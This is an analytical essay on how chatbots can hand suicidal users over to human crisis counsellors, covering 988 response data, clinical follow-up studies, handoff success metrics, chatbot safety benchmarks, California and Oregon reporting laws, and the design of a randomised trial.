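Maya waited eleven minutes between accepting the offer and seeing the counsellor's first message. During that time the chatbot should check whether her immediate danger has changed, help her get through the next few minutes, and tell her truthfully what is happening. It could suggest putting the tablets in another room, or begin a safety plan for the counsellor to finish. It should not start exploring her childhood or her separation, because the counsellor might arrive partway through.

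It should also avoid promises it cannot keep. If nobody has taken the case, it should not tell Maya, "Someone will be with you in two minutes." It can say, "I've asked a counsellor to join, and nobody has answered yet. I'll try another service at 23:37," which is less comforting, but she can rely on it. Ordinary product limits should not apply either, so the conversation must continue even if she has used up her free messages for the day.

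A doctor abandons a patient by ending care the patient still needs without giving them a reasonable chance to find someone else. A chatbot company usually has no such relationship with its users, so the legal term may not apply. The moral complaint still makes sense when a user discloses something they may never have told anyone, and the chatbot gives them a phone number and ends the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz write that cutting off a conversation effectively abandons a user in a moment of crisis, and that this may itself be a harm.

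The chatbot should stay in contact while the user waits for a counsellor. Every extra message is another chance for it to say something dangerous, which is a good reason to limit what it does and even to switch to a short, tested script. With a script, it can still ask whether the user is safe and whether anyone has answered. It can also remind them that a counsellor is coming, so that they do not settle for the chatbot instead.

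### Whether the crisis line can answer

Callers to 988 choose a service from a menu, and the system then routes them to a crisis centre. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) lists results for every state, which add up to about 500,000 calls that month. Centres in the caller's own state answered 86.0% of these calls, 4.6% went to national backup centres, and in the other 9.4% the caller disconnected first.

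The national figure combines states with very different results. Rhode Island's centre answered 99% of calls, after an average of 1.6 seconds. Texas centres answered 68%, after an average of 49 seconds, while 13% of calls went to the national backup and 19% ended before anyone answered. Users in these two states therefore have quite different chances of reaching someone when a chatbot refers them to the same number.

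GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that callers may change their minds or lose the connection, so not every disconnected call is a failure of the service. But the count of disconnected calls starts only after the menu, so it leaves out people who hang up while listening to the options.

Maya wants to type, but answers to texts and chats have been less predictable than answers to calls. GAO gives monthly figures from July 2022 to September 2025.

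| Contact | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Text | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes |
| Chat | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes |

If a local centre does not answer, 988 generally passes a call to a national backup centre after two minutes, and a text or chat after five. Officials chose these limits to keep waits short while giving local counsellors, who know the nearby services, a chance to respond. People who ask for Spanish have no backup, because the backup centres work only in English. A chatbot could find them another service, but only if it could detect that they were still waiting. 988's published procedures do not describe any signal it could use for this.

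By March 2026 the line was receiving 15% more contacts than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that service stayed broadly consistent in the 2025 fiscal year, despite a 23% rise in contacts and cuts to the federal staff who oversee the line.

Better handoffs from chatbots could still add a lot of work for 988, which received about 673,000 calls, texts and chats in September 2025, or about 157,000 a week. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If a fifth of them are American and a better handoff leads one in ten of those Americans to contact 988, that would add 20,000 contacts a week, an increase of 13%, which is almost a year's growth at the recent rate. If half of those Americans made contact, the increase would be 64%. A company planning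 a live connection should test it in a few places first, and probably help to pay for the counsellors.

The service an AI refers people to can also close. In June 2025, 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people received 69,571 contacts. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the Trump administration closed it the next month, although use had been rising. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that the service has since reopened and its use has rebounded. During the closure, a chatbot with an outdated directory could have sent a teenager to an option that no longer existed.

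### Clinicians who already receive cases from AI

In some health services, clinicians already expect cases from an AI system. The largest example is Limbic Access, a chatbot that people in England use to refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies. It asks about their symptoms and sends the answers with the referral to the local service, where a clinician assesses the patient.

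Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, examined 129,400 referrals to 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that did not. The increase was larger among some minority groups, including 29% among people from ethnic minorities. The study did not randomise services, and several of the researchers worked for Limbic. It also counted referrals, which do not show whether patients recovered. An observational study by Rollwage and colleagues (2023) linked the tool to shorter assessments, fewer dropouts and better recovery rates.

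Limbic avoids most of the problems Maya faces because the patient has chosen to seek treatment and given their details, and the service expects referrals and has staff to read them. But Limbic is a route into routine therapy, so we can learn little from its results about finding a counsellor at midnight.

Google has tested a stricter division of labour for medical diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's medical chatbot, AMIE, that could question patients but not give them individual medical advice. AMIE wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician then edited the draft and decided what to send, and so remained accountable for the advice.

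The researchers used actors in 60 scenarios to compare AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who worked under the same restriction. AMIE took better histories and wrote better summaries, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. The comparison somewhat favours AMIE, because clinicians do not normally take a history without being able to give advice. The actors were also in no danger while they waited for the physician.

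*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) reports a study in which 100 adult patients at a Boston hospital chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A human supervisor watched every conversation live and could stop it, and the patient's own clinician remained in charge of their care. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. That would be far too high for a service with millions of users.

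Assigning a supervisor to each conversation is also too expensive for such a service. Reviewing cases afterwards costs less but leaves the patient waiting, and a physician who approves hundreds of good drafts may stop reading them closely. That physician would still be formally responsible, much like the emergency doctor whose patient is waiting for a bed.

### After the first conversation

The danger continues after the first contact, and follow-up is better supported by evidence than most other parts of the handoff. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*, studied 1,640 patients at nine hospitals for American veterans. At five of the hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then made follow-up phone calls, starting within 72 hours of discharge.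 On each call they asked about suicide risk, reviewed the plan and changed it if necessary, and encouraged the patient to attend treatment. The other four hospitals gave usual care.

Over six months, 3.0% of patients in the first group and 5.3% in the second showed suicidal behaviour, or one fewer person for every 44 who received the plan and calls. Patients in the first group also had about twice the odds of attending at least one mental health appointment. The study did not randomise patients or hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of these results. It also tested the plan and the calls together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

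*Association of Suicide Prevention Interventions With Subsequent Suicide Attempts, Linkage to Follow-up Care, and Depression Symptoms for Acute Care Settings* (Doupnik et al., 2020) is a meta-analysis of 14 studies of brief interventions in emergency departments and similar settings, with 4,270 patients. It found 31% lower odds of a later suicide attempt and about three times the odds of reaching follow-up care, but no clear effect on depression. If 10% of patients would otherwise have attempted suicide, this would fall to about 7%. The interventions ranged from safety plans to phone calls and help with appointments, so the average does not show which works best.

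Crisis lines also ring people back. Gould and colleagues (2018), in *Follow-up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied 550 callers who received follow-up from six centres. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This figure doesn't measure lives saved, because there was no comparison group and people who agree to both the calls and an interview are likely to be the ones who valued the calls.

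### Whether software can make the follow-up call

A chatbot could send an automated check-in to every user it had referred, at almost no cost. The nearest evidence comes from *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention* (Comtois and colleagues, 2019), a trial with 658 members of the American armed forces. Half of them received 11 short, friendly texts over a year. The texts had no significant effect on the two main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents serious enough for hospital admission or evacuation. But among participants the researchers could follow up, 9.0% of those who got the texts attempted suicide, compared with 14.9% of the others.

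The result for attempts is promising but was a secondary outcome, so it needs repeating. The trial suggests that a very short message can help, but clinicians answered the replies, so it did not test messages sent with nobody available to respond.

Callers in the veterans' study expressed concern, but they could also notice that a patient sounded worse, decide that the plan was no longer enough, and arrange something else. Current language models could probably handle much of that conversation, but they could not take responsibility for the decision. Some people would also value the call less if they knew that no person had thought of them.

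A check-in that gets no reply is the hardest to interpret. Only 41.3% of the flagged Koko users answered the app's follow-up questions. At that rate, 59 of every 100 users would not reply to a chatbot's check-in, and the company would not know which of them were asleep, annoyed or dead. The automation would save less than half of the work if staff telephoned all 59, but if they called none, the check-in would miss the people who needed it most.

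The user can decide this in advance. Before the first conversation ends, the counsellor could ask, "If you don't answer tomorrow, what would you like us to do?" Maya might choose a second text, then a call, and then a message to a friend. Software could send the texts and track the times, while a person made the call and handled any reply in which she sounded worse. For someone at high risk, the first follow-up should come from a person until a trial shows that an automated one works as well.

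## Measuring whether a handoff succeeded

A trial of any part of a handoff, including automated follow-up, needs a definition of success. The easiest things to count are the least informative about the user's health. A company can count in seconds how many helpline banners it has displayed, but learning whether anyone is safer takes months and help from people outside the company. Saltz and Leibowicz list points on which AI companies have not agreed, including how to measure effectiveness and how to report results while protecting users' privacy.

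### Eight measures, from detection to health

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need detected | Users in need whom the system flags | All users who need a person | Company, if clinicians also read unflagged conversations |
| Referral shown | Flagged users who see a referral | Flagged users | Company |
| Offer accepted | Users who agree to make contact | Users who see a referral | Company |
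| Person connected | Users who reach a responder | Users who agree | Crisis service |
| Message understood | Cases in which the responder can restate the main facts | Cases in which the responder got a message | Responder, user or an observer |
| Responsibility accepted | Requests that a named responder takes on | Requests sent | Crisis service |
| Need met | Users who say later that they got the help they needed | Users who reach a responder | User |
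| Health outcome | Users who attempt suicide within six months | All users who need a person | Health records, or the user |

The apparent success rate can vary several-fold depending on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 users need a person in a given week. The system flags 640 of them and shows 600 a referral. Of those 600, 150 agree to make contact and 120 reach a counsellor.

| Denominator | Share who reached a counsellor |
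|---|---|
| The 150 who agreed | 80% |
| The 600 who saw a referral | 20% |
| The 640 whom the system flagged | 19% |
| The 1,000 who needed a person | 12% |

All four percentages are correct, and a company could advertise the first while a critic quoted the last. A company can also improve a percentage by helping fewer people. If it showed the referral only to the 300 users who seemed most interested, and 110 of them reached a counsellor, the rate among those who saw it would rise from 20% to 37%, but ten fewer people would get help. The company should therefore report the number of people helped with every percentage, and choose the denominator before it sees any results.

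In the Koko trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues decided in advance to keep every flagged user in the analysis, including the 281 who said the software had made a mistake. Some of those users later reported using a crisis service, so dropping them would have removed people the trial was meant to help.

The widest denominator is the hardest to estimate because it includes people the software missed. In the earlier illustration of a million chatbot users, 540 true cases were among about 979,000 unflagged people, or one in 1,800. Clinicians who read 10,000 of those users' conversations at random would find five or six true cases. It would be more efficient to read mostly conversations that scored just below the cut-off, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, and to weight the results accordingly.

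### Counting harm

A company also needs to count what goes wrong, because otherwise it could improve its scores on several of those measures by pressing every unhappy user to call a helpline.

| Harm | What to count | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded alerts | Share of alerts that the user and the recipient both call unnecessary | A user who is angry about the alert may deny a real danger |
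| Users who leave | Share who end the conversation within minutes of a referral | Some leave because they are making the call |
| Less disclosure | Share of escalated users who mention suicidal thoughts again within three months | Silence can also mean recovery |
| Delays for others | Share of the crisis service's callers who wait too long | Demand may have risen for other reasons |

Comparing randomised groups solves some of these problems. In the Dutch trial, 241 of the 610 visitors assigned to the tailored reply left before the end (39.5%), compared with 209 of the 612 assigned to the general advice (34.2%), according to Van der Burgt and colleagues' totals. The gap is just small enough that chance could explain it. But nearly everyone had already named their reason for not calling, so most of those who left did so at or after the point where the two versions diverged. The tailored reply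 was meant to keep people engaged, but it may have caused a few to leave.

If users stop mentioning suicide after a chatbot alerts a parent, its logs can't show whether they feel better or have learnt to keep quiet. An anonymous survey outside the chatbot could help distinguish these explanations. If users randomised to a design with alerts disclosed fewer suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but reported as many in the survey as other users, the alerts probably discouraged disclosure.

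### What hospitals measure

Hospitals have instruments for several of these steps. In direct observation, a trained assessor watches a handoff and scores it. Assessors using one form, the Handoff CEX, rate both the sender and the receiver from 1 to 9 on qualities such as organisation, communication and clinical judgement. Observation is the best way to find out whether the receiver asked questions or repeated the plan. But people take more care when somebody is watching, and an assessor who doesn't know the patient can give a high score to a fluent handoff that leaves out the most important fact. The assessor also doesn't see what happens to the patient afterwards.

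A text handoff from a chatbot would be easier to assess, since the assessor doesn't have to be in the room. With the user's permission, they could compare the conversation, the summary and the counsellor's first few messages. In Maya's case, the assessor would check whether the counsellor asked early if she had taken anything.

The Care Transitions Measure is instead a survey of patients. After leaving hospital, they rate how much they agree with statements such as that they understood their responsibilities in looking after their health. The survey has a 15-statement version and a three-statement version, and the answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. It can reveal that a patient found a plan unclear when staff thought it was clear, but not whether the next clinician received the plan or whether a patient who understood it could get an appointment. The sickest patients may also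 be the least likely to respond.

American health insurers report what share of patients have a mental health follow-up visit within seven days and within 30 days of leaving a psychiatric hospital. A companion measure covers people who went to an emergency department for mental illness or self-harm. Insurers calculate both measures from payment claims, so the results don't depend on patients answering a survey. The denominator includes every eligible discharge or visit, whether or not the patient wanted follow-up.

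Insurance claims show that a visit took place, but not whether it helped. A ten-minute visit counts as a success even if the clinician has never heard of the patient's suicide attempt. Calls to a free crisis line don't count, so a patient who talks to one every night is recorded as a failure. People without insurance don't appear in the data. Seven days is also far too long for someone in Maya's position. A version for chatbots might report the share of users who reached a responder within ten minutes and the share who had a follow-up contact within 24 hours.

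### Why clicks and satisfaction mislead

Companies can most easily measure what happens on the user's screen, such as a click on a helpline link. But a user who clicks may not call, or may hang up during the menu or while waiting in the queue. Clicks can also undercount calls, as in the Dutch trial, which could not trace anyone who called later.

User satisfaction is no more reliable as a measure of success. About three-quarters of the Koko users who answered the follow-up survey rated the app's help as good. That share did not differ detectably between the two groups, although more people in the message group reported using a service. In the Dutch trial, the tailored reply raised satisfaction but not use of the helpline button.

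Even a confirmed connection does not show that anyone got better. In the EQUIP trial, nearly everyone enrolled with the quitline, but this did not increase the number who stopped smoking. An intervention can also improve one health outcome without clearly improving another. The meta-analysis of brief interventions in emergency departments found fewer suicide attempts but no clear effect on depression, so a trial that measured only depression would have missed the benefit.

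### The missing answers in the Koko trial

Surveys can measure what people do outside the platform, but many people do not reply. In the Koko trial, 159 of the 325 people who answered in the message group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 130 of the 327 who answered in the control group. In the message group, 450 people did not answer, and in the control group, 478 did not. The result for all 1,580 flagged users depends on what those 928 people did.

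| Assumption about those who did not answer | Message group (775) | Control group (805) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used services as often as those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | +9 points |
| None used a service | 20.5% | 16.1% | +4 points |
| All used a service | 78.6% | 75.5% | +3 points |
| Best case: all in the message group did, none in the control group | 78.6% | 16.1% | +62 points |
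| Worst case: none in the message group did, all in the control group | 20.5% | 75.5% | −55 points |

For example, the message group's rate in the best case is (159 + 450) / 775, or 78.6%. The article reports a relative increase of 20% for the second row, but its percentages imply 27%.

The last two rows are absurd as predictions, but they show how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing users. Without any such assumption, the data allow anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm. A more useful test is how much the missing users in the two groups would have to differ for the benefit to disappear. If 39.8% of the missing users in the control group and 33.1% of those in the message group had used a service, the two groups would have come out equal. That is a gap of about seven percentage points, and the gap needed stays close to that at lower rates of use.

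A gap of seven points is possible. People who ignored the message's advice might have skipped the survey because they were embarrassed to say so, while control users had received no such advice. But the two groups answered at almost the same rate (41.9% and 40.6%), which gives no sign that the message discouraged replies. Jaroszewski and colleagues also filled in the missing answers statistically from what they knew about each user, and got nearly the same result. However, that method can correct only for differences the app recorded, and the app recorded very little. People who did not answer were somewhat more likely to be high-risk (50.6%, against 45.8% of those who answered), although chance could explain this.

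The answers may also be biased. The bot that had recommended the services later asked users whether they had tried them. Those who had just read its encouragement may have felt more pressure to say yes. Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend that future studies use objective measures, such as tracking with cookies. A record from the crisis service would be better still, because it would show whether anyone answered.

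### What simulated benchmarks score

Developers can use a simulated benchmark to test a chatbot's replies before release, without surveying real users. One language model plays a user in distress, the chatbot replies, and another model scores the conversation.

VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, scores whether a chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of an AI. Each of the five gets a rating of "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", unless there was no risk to respond to. The most serious fault determines the rating, so a long, careful reply can be rated "high potential for harm" because of one omission.

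In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked these scores against clinicians' ratings. They generated 90 conversations between ten simulated characters and three chatbots, and three of the company's clinicians rated each one. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was about as high, at 0.81.

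The four models tested as judges caught between 82 and 90 of the 106 ratings in which a majority of clinicians found potential harm. That is good enough for comparing versions of a chatbot, but not for clearing any particular reply as safe. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes. They disagreed in about a third of their ratings on guiding users to human care, the part of the benchmark closest to a handoff.

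The chatbots' results resemble those from *DistressBench*, where models recognised a crisis more reliably than they referred the user. Clinicians found that a chatbot had missed signs of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but they judged in 53.3% that it had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 15.2% that it had not given the user a specific 24-hour crisis service. All three chatbots are now at least a generation old, so these figures are better evidence of what the benchmark can detect than of how current products perform.

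The simulated users are a weaker point. Clinicians rated the way these users communicated as only "somewhat realistic", and how openly the users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions in 36.5% of ratings. A conversation designed to test a guarded user may therefore test a more talkative one, or the reverse. None of the simulated users was under 18. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outside clinicians might agree less with the scores. Spring Health has since changed the benchmark, and Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether its results carry over to real users' outcomes.

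*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more topics in less detail, testing 12 models in eight areas that include privacy, fairness and crisis escalation. For escalation, GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5.1 did best, and models built for mental health did consistently worse than general-purpose ones at identifying a crisis, judging its severity and escalating it. Most models also tended to classify violent thoughts as no crisis, a mistake that a benchmark limited to suicide would not reveal.

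Both benchmarks end when the chatbot offers help, because the user is simulated and there is no counsellor to contact. A developer could program the simulated user to accept or refuse, but the acceptance rate would then reflect the developer's guess. A perfect score shows that the chatbot recognised the risk and offered suitable help, but not that any user would reach a counsellor.

A company could extend a simulation by arranging to send a crisis service labelled test cases at quiet times. Counsellors would read each summary and write down what they would ask first, and the company would check whether they had understood the main danger. The tests would also reveal dead links, closed services and requests that get lost in a queue, without subjecting a distressed person to these failures.

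### What California will count

California will soon require companies to report some figures on real users. SB 243, available in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, each operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many crisis referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

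A count of notifications corresponds to the numerator of "referral shown", without the denominator. One user who sees the same banner 20 times adds 20 to the count. A high total could mean that a company has many users, that its users are unusually distressed, or that its software raises many false alarms. The classifier in the earlier illustration flagged 20,930 people, while perfect software would have flagged 1,500. If each flag produced one notification, a company using the perfect software would report 93% fewer referrals, and a newspaper might accuse it of neglecting its users.

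The count can still show that a company is doing almost nothing. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a chatbot with a million weekly users should show a referral to about 1,500 people a week. If a company with that many users reported only 500 notifications in a year, it would need to explain why. A sudden fall in the count after a software update would also be worth investigating.

The version of SB 243 before the legislature in July 2025 would also have required counts of suicidal ideation and third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the report to listed items, which don't include the results. AB 1988, a bill that the Assembly discussed in May 2026, would restore some of the reporting. According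 to CalMatters, it would require annual reports, starting in 2028, on credible expressions of a crisis and on the pauses that the chatbot must then impose.

Oregon and Washington adapted California's approach. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a law firm's summary, explains that companies there publish their referral counts online instead of sending them to a state agency. Oregon also requires companies to describe how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This is useful because it covers what happens after the referral is offered, but describing a procedure does not show that it works.

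A company could issue many referrals without connecting anyone to help, so people may read too much into these counts. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, from the crisis charity Lines for Life, describes the data as a public record of "whether platforms are connecting people to help". To measure connections, a state would need crisis services to report how many contacts came from each chatbot.

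A newer Californian law, SB 1119, may produce better evidence about children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses the version that legislators considered in July, which gave companies 12 hours to notify a parent with a linked account. That version also provided for confidential annual independent audits and for researcher access to anonymised totals from them. Auditors could check the denominators that SB 243 leaves out.

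Lecher notes that companies could be liable for failing to act. If an unneeded alert carries no similar risk, a company has a reason to alert parents too often. Auditors should therefore ask for the share of alerts that turned out to be unnecessary, as well as for the late ones.

### A trial of two handoff designs

None of these sources can show which design connects more people to a human responder. That requires a randomised trial. A sensible first trial would compare a one-tap helpline link with a chat transfer in which the chatbot stays in the conversation until a counsellor writes. Both groups would see a crisis number immediately, and the trial would exclude anyone who needed an ambulance.

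The system should randomise users when it first flags them. Koko assigned people when they joined, because its existing software worked that way, and only 4% of them ever entered the trial. Early assignment was harmless there because the two versions differed only after a flag. But it could bias a trial of alerts, where users who knew about the alerts might hide their distress and never be flagged. Everyone should stay in their assigned group, even if they close the chat at once.

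The main outcome could be whether the counsellor and user have a conversation within an hour that covers at least the user's immediate safety. This is fairer than counting the counsellor's first on-screen message as success, which would favour the chat transfer almost by definition. Researchers should ask users a day later whether their need was met, and measure harm at the same time.

The trial's size depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose the link leads 40% of users to a conversation, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number needed in each group is about:

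*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52] / (0.48 − 0.40)² ≈ 600

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the company could follow up only 41.3% of participants, as in the Koko trial, it would have to randomise about 1,450 people to each group to end up with 600.

Recruiting more people restores the trial's precision but does not reduce bias. With 58.7% of answers missing from both groups, the gap between the best and worst cases would be as wide with a million participants as with a thousand. The money would be better spent on finding out what happened to every participant.

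Health outcomes need larger trials because they are rarer. In the study of American veterans, the rate of suicidal behaviour under usual care was 5.3%. Detecting a fall to 4.3% would take about 7,200 people in each group. Few hospitals could recruit that many. If one in 50 of the million people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week agreed to take part, OpenAI could recruit enough people in a week, though it would still have to follow them for months.

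The two groups could also affect each other, because they would share counsellors. If chat transfers filled the queue, people using the link would wait longer, which would make the transfer look better than it was. The company could avoid this by switching all users in a region from one design to the other every week, in random order. Users in the same week would then have similar experiences, so the trial would need more people.

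### Consent and confirmation

A person in crisis may find it hard to read a consent form, and a long one could delay help. The Dutch trial asked visitors for consent on an information page before the self-test, which respected their choice but limited the results to volunteers. Koko relied on terms of service that let it share users' posts for research. The company recorded no ages, but a separate survey that year found that its users' average age was about 18, so minors almost certainly took part without a parent knowing. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much app users should be told about such experiments.

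Consent in advance would be better. A chatbot could ask users at a calm moment whether they would join a study of how it connects people with help, and let them withdraw at any time. Those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the company should report how many refused. If an ethics committee waived individual consent for a trial because both designs were already in ordinary use, the company should still tell participants afterwards.

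The trial also requires data on who reached a counsellor, which many users would not want an AI company to hold. The simplest solution is to give each group a different phone number or chat link that leads to the same service. The service would count the contacts through each and share only the two totals, so the company would not learn which users called. The totals would miss people who already knew the ordinary number and used it, and would count some people twice.

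One-time codes would be more accurate than a survey because they would cover nearly everyone who used the link or transfer, not only those who chose to answer. The system would attach a random code to each referral, and the crisis service would record whether a conversation took place under that code and how soon. An independent research group would match the codes to the two designs, send the company the group totals, and delete the codes after a fixed period. Users who declined to pass on the code would still get the same help.

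### When to stop

An independent board of clinicians, statisticians and people who have lived through suicidal crises should review the results during the trial and have the power to stop it. The board should set its stopping rules in advance, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If it looks at the data five times and applies the ordinary 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good designs. Stricter thresholds at the early reviews can keep that chance close to 5%.

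The board should need less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit. It might pause the trial if people in one group were clearly more likely to leave without help, if waits for the crisis line's other callers passed an agreed limit, or if a fault left requests unanswered. The board would need to review any death immediately but would not automatically end the trial, since some people in crisis may die whichever design they get. It would have to consider whether the design contributed and whether deaths were more common in one group.

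Deciding whether to stop the trial is harder when the chat transfer succeeds early. It might connect so many more people than the link in the first month that continuing to offer the link would seem unfair. But if the board stopped the trial then, nobody would learn whether the extra conversations led to fewer suicide attempts. The board could instead stop assigning new users to the link but keep following everyone already in the trial for the full six months.
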